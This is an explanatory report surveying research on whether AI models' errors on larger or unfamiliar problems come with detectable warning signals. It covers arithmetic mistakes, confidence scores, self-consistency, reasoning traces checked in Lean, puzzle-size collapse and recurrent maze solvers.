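GPT-5.2 returned 10314 instead of 10414. In the last step, the tens column is 5 + 6 = 11, which carries 1 into the hundreds column. Leaving out that carry gives exactly 10314, though this doesn't prove that the model multiplied this way and forgot it. The wrong answer still has the right number of digits and the right first and last digits, and it is off by less than 1%.

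In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that when Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, gets a multiplication wrong, its answer is typically close to the correct one. They asked it and four other small models to answer 16,991 multiplications directly, with problems of up to three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right overall, but 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%, so a rough estimate would rarely expose them.

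Checking whether the product should be odd or even wouldn't help much either. When the model got the last digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 89.8% of the time. Much of this is because most products are even, and so were most of the model's last digits. The tens digits are more surprising, because 92.7% of the 3,542 wrong ones had the right parity, while random errors would give about 44%. The Llama and Gemma models in the test showed no such pattern, so it may be specific to Qwen models.

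Casting out nines, an old bookkeeper's check, does much better, though few tasks outside arithmetic have a check this quick. It adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left, and treats 9 as 0. Both 127 and 82 reduce to 1, so their product must reduce to 1 × 1 = 1. The correct answer, 10414, reduces to 1, but the model's answer, 10314, reduces to 0. The check always catches a single missed carry, because the missed carry changes the total by a power of ten, and every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by nine. It misses digits in the wrong order and pairs of errors that cancel out.

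### Sure of the first digit, unsure of the last

A model's confidence may reveal errors that the form of its answer doesn't. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) measured how confident three open models from 2023 were in each digit when multiplying without writing any steps. They ran each model many times with a random part of the network switched off and recorded how often it produced each digit. The table gives the average probability of the correct digit for two of the models, with ten problems per size.

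| Digits in each factor | Llama 2-13B, first digit | Llama 2-13B, last digit | Mistral-7B, first digit | Mistral-7B, last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

This is the opposite of what one would expect from how hard each digit is to compute. Finding the last digit of 592 × 392 only requires multiplying 2 by 2, while the first digit can depend on the whole calculation. But rounding is enough for a good guess at the first digit. Since 600 × 400 is 240,000, the product probably starts with 2. Gambardella and colleagues think the models do something similar.

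The last digit may give a warning, but the table doesn't settle whether it does. It shows the probability of the correct digit, which a user can't look up without knowing the answer. A value of 0.13 could mean that the model spread its probability over many digits, which would be a useful warning, or that it put most of it on one wrong digit, which would not. In the one example that Gambardella and colleagues show in detail, 592 × 392 = 232064, both Llama models' outputs varied at the sixth digit. They produced the correct 4 in only about 20% of runs, and their most common output was the stop symbol. Stopping there leaves a five-digit answer that is about ten times too small, but a digit count wouldn't catch the error because some products of three-digit numbers have five digits.

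The team then gave the models every correct digit except the last. For five-digit factors, this raised the probability of the correct last digit from 0.13 to 0.43 in Llama 2-13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 in Mistral-7B. The last digit of a product doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so the increase must come from how the models process text. It implies that a model's internal state differs when the digits it has already written are wrong. A detector might be able to use that difference, even though the model didn't use it to avoid the errors.

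The first digit's probability is about the same for five-digit factors as for two-digit ones, so a confidence score based on the start of the answer would miss the decline.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a percentage after its answers stating its confidence, then tested whether that confidence stayed accurate on unfamiliar arithmetic. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 types of question, subdivided by features such as the number of digits. The target percentage in training was GPT-3's actual accuracy on that subtype, so if GPT-3 did worse on longer numbers, it was trained to state lower confidence on them.

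On questions with several valid answers, the stated percentages had a squared error of 22.0, against 34.1 for a constant baseline, the single percentage that scored best on the training questions. On multiplication and division, they did no better than the constant (15.5 against 15.3), and their average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than twice the constant's (19.0 against 8.5 points). Since the new questions differed in kind from the training questions, we can't tell from this experiment whether the percentages would fall on numbers longer than any in training.

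### Training on filtered answers

Lee and colleagues relied on warning signals in a more demanding way. Their models learned from their own answers to problems of increasing size, so any error that escaped detection went into the training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a small transformer on problems with correct answers, up to some size (for example, sums of up to 10 digits).
2. Generate 50,000 new problems that are slightly larger, such as sums of 11 digits, and have the model answer them.
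3. Discard the answers that look suspicious.
4. Add the rest to the training data, as if they were correct, and continue training.
5. Increase the size again and return to step 2.

The procedure supplies no correct answers after step 1. It works because the models usually do fairly well on problems just beyond their training size. For sums with the digits in reverse order, Lee and colleagues got near-perfect results at 100 digits even without the filtering in step 3. With the digits in the usual order, the unfiltered procedure failed after a few rounds because errors in one round caused more errors in the next, which the team calls an error avalanche.

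One filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest answer in the same batch. With this filter alone, accuracy on ordinary addition stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. In multiplication, where the models wrote out their partial products, most wrong outputs were too short, often because a step was missing, and the filter catches those. It can't catch a wrong digit in an answer of normal length, and it has to keep answers that are only somewhat shorter because correct answers vary in length too. It would also fail if the model cut every answer in a batch short by the same amount, since the longest answer would be short as well.

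For the other filter, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four produced it. (The next section covers agreement between repeated samples from one language model, which is a different signal.) With factors of five and six digits, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were right. This filter can catch wrong digits because different models tend to make different mistakes. Unfiltered training gave 13.7% accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers after seven rounds. Both filters together gave nearly 100%, and after 31 rounds the models could multiply nine-digit numbers.

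That still leaves 6.7% of the agreed answers wrong. In each of those cases, at least four models gave the same wrong output. An 11-digit product can be wrong in so many ways that independent errors would almost never match, so the models must have shared some systematic error. Checking whether seeds agree can't detect such an error, and a user who relied on that check would have more reason to trust the wrong answer.

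Shared errors also do more damage than random ones. In one experiment, the team replaced up to 80% of the answers for one problem size with random numbers of the same length, and the model still performed well. Data the model had generated itself, with about the same share of errors, hurt performance more. After a model trained on its own wrong answers, its accuracy on those problems fell further in later rounds. Its confidence in those answers probably rose, since training on an answer makes the model more likely to give it, but the team measured only accuracy.

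Requiring the models to agree also discards many correct answers. Suppose that each of the five models is right 31% of the time, independently of the others. At least three of the other four models then support a correct answer only 9% of the time, so the filter discards 91% of correct answers. The actual loss should be smaller, because an easy problem is probably easy for all five. Someone building a training set can accept the loss because they can always generate more problems, but someone who needs the answer to one particular problem can't.

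Finally, filters only check the problems that come up. Random sums almost never contain long carry chains, so Lee and colleagues built a separate test with at least 500 sums for each chain length. After ten rounds, models that added in reverse order were nearly perfect at every chain length, while models that used the normal order fell to 80% accuracy when a carry ran through all 20 digits.

### Long multiplication in 2026

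Sato measured how large a multiplication a leading model can do without tools or written steps. The measure, called the "zero-error horizon", is the largest size up to which a model gets every problem right. GPT-5.2's horizon was 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right but failed on 127 × 82. In this report's terms, 126 is the limit of an exhaustive checked range. The failure at 127 doesn't imply a collapse, because one error among the 253 products whose larger factor is 127 is enough to set the horizon at 126.

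The measure is strict because a small random test can miss a model's errors. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was only 42. Someone who tried 50 random products up to 99 × 99 would have about an even chance of seeing no errors. The horizon also depends on how the prompt is worded. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts that asked for the same thing.

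Sato suggests treating any three-digit multiplication as a warning. Problem size is a crude signal, but using it requires no access to the model. It is unclear whether a frontier model's confidence is a better signal. Sato recorded answers but not probabilities, and there seems to be no public measurement of how confidence changes with the number of digits in the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and its users can let it run code.

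A model's first-attempt accuracy is also a poor guide to the kind of errors it makes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. For instance, one model with 50% accuracy might solve every problem on half of its attempts, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. Repeating the question would expose the first model's errors but not the second's.

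When a model writes out its multiplication, readers have more to check. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It got the partial products right, 558 and 4340, then added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. The final number looks reasonable on its own, but a reader who adds the partial products will find the mistake.

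## When a model writes out its reasoning, does the failure show?

Written steps give a reader more to check than a bare answer, but larger problems need more steps, and each step can go wrong. Tong and colleagues' one-layer models handled longer chains once the models listed a branch before answering. The researchers ran a similar comparison on full-sized language models. They built PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if ... then". The task is to decide whether each statement is true (meaning it has a proof) or false.

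The team fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Direct-prediction models learned to output only the verdict, while reasoning-trace models learned to first write out a search for a proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. If a statement is false, the trace goes through the available steps in turn, backtracks from each dead end and concludes that there is no proof. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. Both kinds of model did well on new statements of the lengths they were trained on.

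PITA has four parts. FULL allows every kind of statement, and IMPLY allows only "if ... then". OR asks whether a given symbol appears in a list joined by "or". PHP has the longest proofs and uses variants of the pigeonhole principle. This principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. The table gives results on the longer statements for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 32 billion parameters (7 billion for PHP), averaged over five to ten training runs.

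| Part of PITA | Direct: right | Direct: wrong verdict | Reasoning: right | Reasoning: wrong verdict | Reasoning: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 78.6% | 21.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% | 2.3% |
| IMPLY | 34.8% | 65.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| OR | 100% | 0% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| PHP | 83.4% | 16.6% | 36.6% | 14.0% | 49.4% |

A direct-prediction model always gives a verdict, so its wrong answers look just like its right ones. Writing out the proof cut wrong verdicts by more than half on FULL and IMPLY but barely reduced them on PHP, where about half of the traces reached the limit of roughly 32,000 tokens without a verdict. These traces make up 78% of the reasoning models' failures on PHP. They are loud failures because a missing verdict is easy to see, and treating it as a failure never rejects a correct answer.

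That doesn't make the reasoning models safer to use on PHP. If someone discarded the unfinished traces, about half of the statements would remain, and about 28% of their verdicts would be wrong, compared with 17% of all verdicts with direct prediction.

Some of the unfinished traces may have hit the length limit. PHP has 51,000 statements and about 1 billion tokens, so its examples average around 20,000 tokens, and the test used the longer ones. With a higher limit, some of these loud failures might have become right answers or silent errors.

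Besides longer proofs, the IMPLY result reflects a drop in the share of true statements, from 99% in training to 14% among the longer test statements. The direct-prediction models recognized 91% of the true test statements but only 27% of the false ones, so they called about three quarters of all the test statements true. Like the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, they seem to have drifted toward the most common training label. The reasoning models showed much less of this tendency. When Tong and colleagues gave true and false statements equal weight, the gap between the reasoning and direct-prediction models on IMPLY shrank, but reasoning still did better on FULL and IMPLY and worse on OR and PHP.

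### Right verdicts from broken proofs

In one FULL example, the statement was "if (True or p₁) and (p₂ implies p₂), then p₃". It is false, because the "if" part always holds and p₃ can be anything. After three correct steps, the model took a rule that derives any conclusion from a contradiction and applied it to "True or p₁", which isn't a contradiction. It then declared the proof complete and the statement true. The text looked like ordinary Lean code, and the trace was shorter than the correct one. A reader who doesn't know the rule would probably miss the error, but Lean rejects the step.

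To measure how often this happens, Tong and colleagues replayed traces from one 7-billion-parameter model per part, on 100 longer statements each. A trace passed if it reached a verdict, Lean accepted every step, and the intermediate goals the model wrote down matched Lean's. In the following counts, calculated from their percentages, a failed replay counts as a warning signal and a missing verdict counts as wrong.

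| Part of PITA | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 10 of 14 | 14 of 86 |
| IMPLY | 26 of 41 | 34 of 59 |
| OR | 5 of 5 | 9 of 95 |
| PHP | 49 of 52 | 14 of 48 |

The replay helps detect wrong answers on three of the four parts. On IMPLY it is nearly useless, because it finds faults in 58% of the traces that reach the right verdict and 63% of those that reach the wrong one. Of the 40 IMPLY traces that passed, 15 still ended in the wrong verdict, even though every step was legal.

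A stricter test is whether the finished proof proves the statement. Fifty-two proofs passed, and all 52 came with the right verdict, as they must if Lean is sound. But on IMPLY the model called 37 statements true and gave a valid proof for only one, and on PHP it called 15 true and gave a valid proof for none. The test also applies only to statements the model calls true, because a failed search doesn't prove that a statement is false. Depending on the part, 61% to 87% of the longer statements were false.

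These models imitated fixed example proofs. Most current reasoning models are instead trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards traces that lead to right answers and lets the models develop their own style of working. They usually write in ordinary language, which Lean can't check.

### The 2025 dispute over puzzle size

Reasoning models of that type were the subject of a public argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could vary, and used a simulator to check every move. The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight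 and 1,023 for ten.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and reached nearly zero beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. The reasoning traces got longer with size at first, then began to shorten close to the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, made little difference.

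A collapse like this can happen without a sudden change in the model. If a model has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, it will complete 31 moves without an error 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. But a constant error rate doesn't fit everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but made its first error before move 50 with twelve.

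One objection, from Alex Lawsen, was that the models had hit their output limits. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) calculate how many tokens a solution needs. If a move takes about 5 tokens and the model has to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, n disks need about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens. That is about 20,000 for six disks and 81,000 for seven, which is over the limit of 64,000. A model that writes the list only once needs about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens, which stays under the limit up to 13 disks.

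Su and colleagues then repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No output hit the limit, and accuracy still collapsed. They also let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a simulator that showed the resulting position and blocked illegal moves. This spared the models from keeping track of the disks, but they failed at even smaller sizes than before, often by going around in circles. (The team ran each test only once.)

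Another objection concerned River Crossing, where N pairs of people must cross a river in a boat with k seats, under rules about who may be together. The puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used three seats for all the larger instances, so no list of moves could have been correct for instances with more than five pairs.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable instances only. With four seats, the model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and three seats, which has very few solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty, and a user who set a limit on it would exclude many instances that the model can solve.

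This objection doesn't explain all of the original River Crossing results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model rarely saw larger versions of the puzzle in training.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs short on the Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks on, so the output limit can't fully explain the failures on that puzzle.

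None of these experiments included a model from 2026, so the sizes at which the models failed shouldn't be taken as limits on current ones. Failures in current models may look similar, though. A long list of wrong moves looks much like a long list of right ones until someone runs it through a simulator. This check is easy for puzzles, because the simulator needs only the rules, not the solution.

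### Would falling effort work as an alarm?

A model's reasoning traces can get shorter on puzzles beyond its reach. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this drop as an implicit recognition that the task is infeasible. Counting tokens would detect the drop, so it could be a useful warning, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would work as one.

The main problem with using trace length as a warning is that it rises and then falls as puzzles grow, so the same length can come from a small puzzle or from one that is much too large. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens for a puzzle with four disks, 15,000 for seven and 5,000 for twelve. A rule that flags short traces would also flag the four-disk puzzle, which the model gets right. Telling the two apart requires knowing the number of disks, and someone who knows that can refuse any puzzle larger than the sizes already checked.

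The drop in effort also comes late. As puzzles grow, the model goes through a range of sizes where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and there a user most needs help telling which answers to trust. Effort is still rising in that range. By the time it falls, almost every answer is wrong, so the drop may show that a puzzle size is too large for the model, but it hardly helps to tell right answers from wrong ones on puzzles of the same size.

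The pattern also varies across models and tasks. Shojaee and colleagues found that the drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most on the instance where it did worst, so a long trace was a sign of poor performance there. On PHP, the common failure was a trace that never ended.

Part of the drop in token use can also come from how tokens are counted. When Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the Tower of Hanoi in short stretches, the total number of tokens fell at eight disks and above. Each trial stopped at the first mistake, so an early mistake kept the total low. Early stopping doesn't explain why the number of tokens per request also fell. When two copies of the model took turns instead, token use stayed high at every size. In most trials, the copies moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule and never reached the goal.

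Returning to earlier positions is probably a better sign of failure than falling effort. A shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi never repeats a position, so a program that records positions can detect a loop without knowing the solution. It would miss any failure in which the model keeps reaching new positions.

### Stated confidence

PITA and the puzzle experiments varied problem size. Most research on warning signals in reasoning models varies only difficulty or subject, using ordinary benchmark questions. The experiments below on confidence, length, agreement, settling and hidden states all do the same. Harder questions often need longer solutions, so these results are relevant to size, but they don't isolate its effect.

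The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, did this with four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong. Letting them reason more made them even more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. This is a bad sign for larger problems, which call for more reasoning.

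The team also had a model read the earlier trace, look for flaws and state its confidence again. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer appears to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models by showing them the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. When they chose from phrases such as "low" or "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points.

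Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. It is less clear whether this would also help identify wrong answers, because confidence could fall equally on right and wrong answers, which would leave the AUROC unchanged. Both teams measured calibration error instead of AUROC.

### Length and agreement between samples

AUROC figures are available for other signals. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, eight open models each answered 1,171 questions eight times. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right.

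| Signal | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among eight answers (Qwen3 with reasoning on) | MATH-500 | 0.918–0.939 |
| Agreement among eight answers (Qwen3 with reasoning on) | Four other benchmarks | 0.805–0.830 |
| Output length (eight models) | Open-ended mathematics | 0.757–0.965 |
| Output length (eight models) | Multiple choice | 0.521–0.798 |
| Probe on internal state (Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters) | Hard mathematics | 0.81 |
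| Eleven features of the written trace (same models) | Hard mathematics | 0.77–0.78 |

Output length predicts errors well on open-ended mathematics because harder problems lead to longer outputs and more errors. Words such as "maybe" and "wait" also seem to predict errors, but mostly because long traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting these words gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after correcting for length. Length also transferred poorly to new kinds of question, and its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when it was moved from MATH-500 to the other benchmarks. On larger instances, length has the same weakness as the probability of a whole answer, because correct solutions get longer too.

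Agreement between samples rests on the idea that an uncertain model will give different answers when asked repeatedly. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measures how alike the mistakes are. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, then the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

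C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if six wrong answers consist of four copies of 12, one 15 and one 20, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

Qwen3 has a switch that turns its reasoning on or off without changing its weights. With reasoning on, its wrong answers were more likely to agree with each other (a higher C) in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH-500, for example, C rose from 0.379 to 0.509 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

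Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. This offset most of the harm that matching errors did to a majority vote over the eight answers. But the model is likely to get oversized instances wrong, so the benefit of fewer errors may disappear on those instances, where matching errors still matter.

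The same paper reports results from a study by Tan and colleagues, which used disagreement among fifteen answers to detect errors. The measure's AUROC was 0.88 for mistakes that varied from sample to sample, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for mistakes that were the same every time.

It isn't obvious whether a model's errors become more or less alike across samples as problems grow. Independent mistakes in a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution would rarely match, so disagreement between samples would reveal them. But a systematic error, such as dropping digits in long sums, would recur in every sample.

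The probability of the final answer can't replace agreement. In a fitted combination of six signals, a higher answer probability counted in favor of an answer when Qwen3-8B's reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. This fits Michael and colleagues' point that a final answer's probability mostly reflects the reasoning already written. The combination did no better than agreement alone outside the benchmark used for fitting.

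### Settling on an answer early

A reasoning trace makes it possible to watch an answer form. At any point, a program can interrupt the model, ask for its answer so far and then let it continue. If the answer has stopped changing or the model has become confident in it, the answer might seem safe to accept. Developers use such rules mainly to save tokens. (Networks that loop over the same layers can have internal stopping signals, which a later section covers.)

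Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, tested two of these rules on five open reasoning models. One rule stops the reasoning when confidence in the trial answer exceeds 0.95. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so longer answers don't score lower just because of their length. The other rule stops the reasoning when three trial answers in a row are the same. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the trial answer was wrong in 44% of the confidence-based stops and 64% of the consistency-based ones.

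Some of these errors would have disappeared if the model had kept reasoning. Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the five, got 81.7% of questions right on average when it finished its reasoning, but 38.5% of its answers were wrong when its confidence first passed 0.95. Across the five models, 42% of the wrong confidence-based stops and 55% of the wrong consistency-based stops were on questions the model later answered correctly. The error rates therefore apply to mid-trace answers, not finished ones. Stricter thresholds reduced the errors but gave up most of the savings from stopping early.

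Both rules did worse on harder questions. Confidence-based stops were wrong 28% of the time on MATH-500 and 61% of the time on AIME 2025, which is harder. Puzzle size seems to have a similar effect. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, Shojaee and colleagues found that correct solutions to small puzzles tended to appear early, while those to medium-sized puzzles appeared late, after several wrong attempts. Beyond the size at which accuracy collapsed, there were no correct solutions, and the model often stuck to an early wrong one. An early answer that doesn't change therefore suggests success on a small puzzle but failure on a large one.

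Min and colleagues' own method tests the trial answer only once the reasoning begins to repeat itself. It saved 26% of tokens with no loss of average accuracy. Its fallback rule may be more interesting as a warning of failure. The rule applies when a trace has passed 50 steps and keeps repeating itself, but hasn't produced an answer that passes the tests. In three models examined closely, 53% to 68% of the answers in such cases were wrong whether or not the model continued. Like PITA's unfinished proofs, these repetitive traces are a possible sign of failure. But because the rule applies only to long traces, length alone may explain some of its ability to predict wrong answers.

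### What hidden states add

The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained reads the internal state of a Qwen3 model at each step of the trace. Its AUROC of 0.81 is only slightly higher than the 0.77 to 0.78 that a simple classifier reached using features such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the team had set in advance as the minimum for saying that a probe uses information in the internal state. Someone who can read the trace therefore gains little from the probe. (Reading the trace is an option only if the model writes one, and a later section looks at signs that frontier models do more of their reasoning out of sight.)

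The team also asked which errors the probe catches. They took each wrong trace, restarted the model from several points along it, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This sorts the wrong traces into three groups:

- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even from the start.
- In a near miss, it still has a real chance of succeeding from every tested point.
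- In the remaining traces, success is possible until some step along the way and almost never happens after it.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of the near misses, 81% of the traces that a single step had made unrecoverable, and about the same share of the capability gaps. It was still well calibrated overall because most traces in the test were correct. Another probe, which read the same internal states but had a different training design, reversed the first probe's ordering and gave near misses higher scores than the traces made unrecoverable by a single step.

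Failures on problems far too large for a model to handle would presumably reflect a capability gap. If the pattern holds for size, the probe would be least likely to flag these failures.

No individual probe located a trace's fatal error more accurately than a rule that used only the trace's length and picked a step near the end.

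## What happens when a maze solver is given a larger or different maze?

Some networks solve problems without writing steps that a reader could check. Maze solvers are the best-studied example. The network receives an image of a maze, with black walls, white corridors and colored squares for the start and the goal, and marks each pixel as on or off the shortest path. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the task with mazes of 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 squares. An answer with even one wrong pixel counts as wrong.

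The standard training set contains 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares. The program that generates them starts with walls everywhere and carves corridors until it has reached every cell. It never creates a loop, so exactly one path leads from the start to the goal.

### From 9×9 to 201×201

The solvers are recurrent-depth networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Each layer combines a pixel only with its neighbors, so information takes many iterations to cross a large maze. Because every iteration uses the same block, users can run more iterations on larger mazes without retraining.

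In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained such networks on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations. The networks solved about half of the 13×13 test mazes with the same 20 iterations, and more than 70% with five more. But extra iterations could also introduce errors. In one example, the output was correct for two iterations, and then a few pixels flipped.

A year later, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named this problem "overthinking" and proposed two remedies. The first was to feed the maze image back into the network at every iteration. The older networks received the image only once, so any damage to their internal state could destroy their only copy of the problem. The second was a training method called progressive loss, which runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains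 it to reach the solution from the resulting state. This discourages behavior that works only at a particular iteration.

The table shows the highest average accuracy each type of network reached at any number of iterations.

| Network, trained on 9×9 mazes | 13×13 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no repeated block | 38% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 86% | 0% |
| Repeated block, image fed back in | 99.9% | 83% |
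| Repeated block, image fed back in, progressive loss | 99.9% | 97% |

On 13×13 mazes, networks without re-injection got worse after about 40 iterations, while those with it stayed at their peak. Bansal and colleagues also replaced a network's internal state after 50 iterations with the state from a different maze. Networks with re-injection recovered and solved the original maze at least 97% of the time, but those without it never did.

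The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Like the 100-digit sums with one wrong digit in the middle, these errors would be hard to spot by eye.

A confidence score could miss these errors too. Schwarzschild and colleagues found confidence "a good surrogate for correctness" and used its average over all pixels to choose which iteration's output to keep. If one pixel in a 13×13 maze (1,024 pixels with padding) has confidence 0.5 and the rest have 1, the average is 0.0005 below 1. In a 201×201 maze, it is 0.000003 below 1. The lowest confidence of any pixel might be a better signal for large mazes, but that would need testing.

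In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues trained a network with about 10,000 parameters on 9×9 mazes for three minutes. It solved all of the 201×201 test mazes when they ran it for 13,000 iterations. The training and test mazes each had only one solution.

### Changing something other than size

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested what happens when mazes differ from the training set in other ways. They used two published networks, both trained on loop-free 9×9 mazes. DT-Net is the best maze solver from Bansal and colleagues. PI-Net comes from another 2022 paper, whose authors trained it to reach the same result whatever internal state it starts from. (The next section covers this property, path independence.)

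The first test varied only the size of the maze, with 100 mazes at each size from 9×9 to 99×99. DT-Net had solved all of them after 3,000 iterations. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 3% at any one size, but DT-Net clearly extrapolated well to larger mazes.

PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes and got worse beyond 59×59. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000, so running it longer wouldn't have helped. Its accuracy also depended on a memory setting in the procedure that searches for its final state. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze with what seems to have been the original setting, so Knutson and colleagues used a much higher one.

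In the training mazes, the start is always a dead end, with one open neighbor. When the start could be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for DT-Net and to 0.94 for PI-Net. Some of the new starts were still dead ends, so accuracy on the others must have been lower. Accuracy fell further with each additional open neighbor.

DT-Net solved every 99×99 maze in the first test but failed on more than a quarter of these 9×9 mazes, which were no larger than the ones it had trained on. More iterations didn't help, and the failure rate stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew. Some outputs were wrong by a pixel or two, while others lacked large parts of the path. On 9×9 mazes, the mistakes were often in or right next to the start square.

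Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes by removing each remaining wall between neighboring cells with some probability. Both networks' accuracy dropped quickly as this probability rose. DT-Net's outputs stopped changing after 30 iterations, so further iterations did not correct its errors.

### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's errors on mazes with loops suggest what it learned. Dead-end filling is a simple way to solve a maze. It repeatedly turns open squares with only one open neighbor into walls until no such squares are left, but always keeps the start and goal open. The following example shows a maze without a loop and the same maze with one wall opened (# is a wall, S the start and G the goal).

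```
No loop      Filled       One loop     Filled

#######      #######      #######      #######
#S....#      #S..###      #S....#      #S....#
###.#.#      ###.###      ###.#.#      ###.#.#
#...#.#      ###.###      #.....#      ###...#
###.###      ###.###      ###.###      ###.###
#....G#      ###..G#      #....G#      ###..G#
#######      #######      #######      #######
```

In the first maze, filling removes the three side branches and leaves the 8-step path. *The Confidence Shortcut* notes that this works in any maze without loops, because every square off the path eventually becomes a dead end. The second maze has the same shortest path, but three squares on that path are part of a loop. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbors, so filling can never start there. The result contains both the 8-step path and a 12-step detour.

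Dead-end filling fails on every maze with a loop, no matter how many times it repeats. Even a loop far from the path makes the answer wrong, because the loop and the corridor leading to it both stay open.

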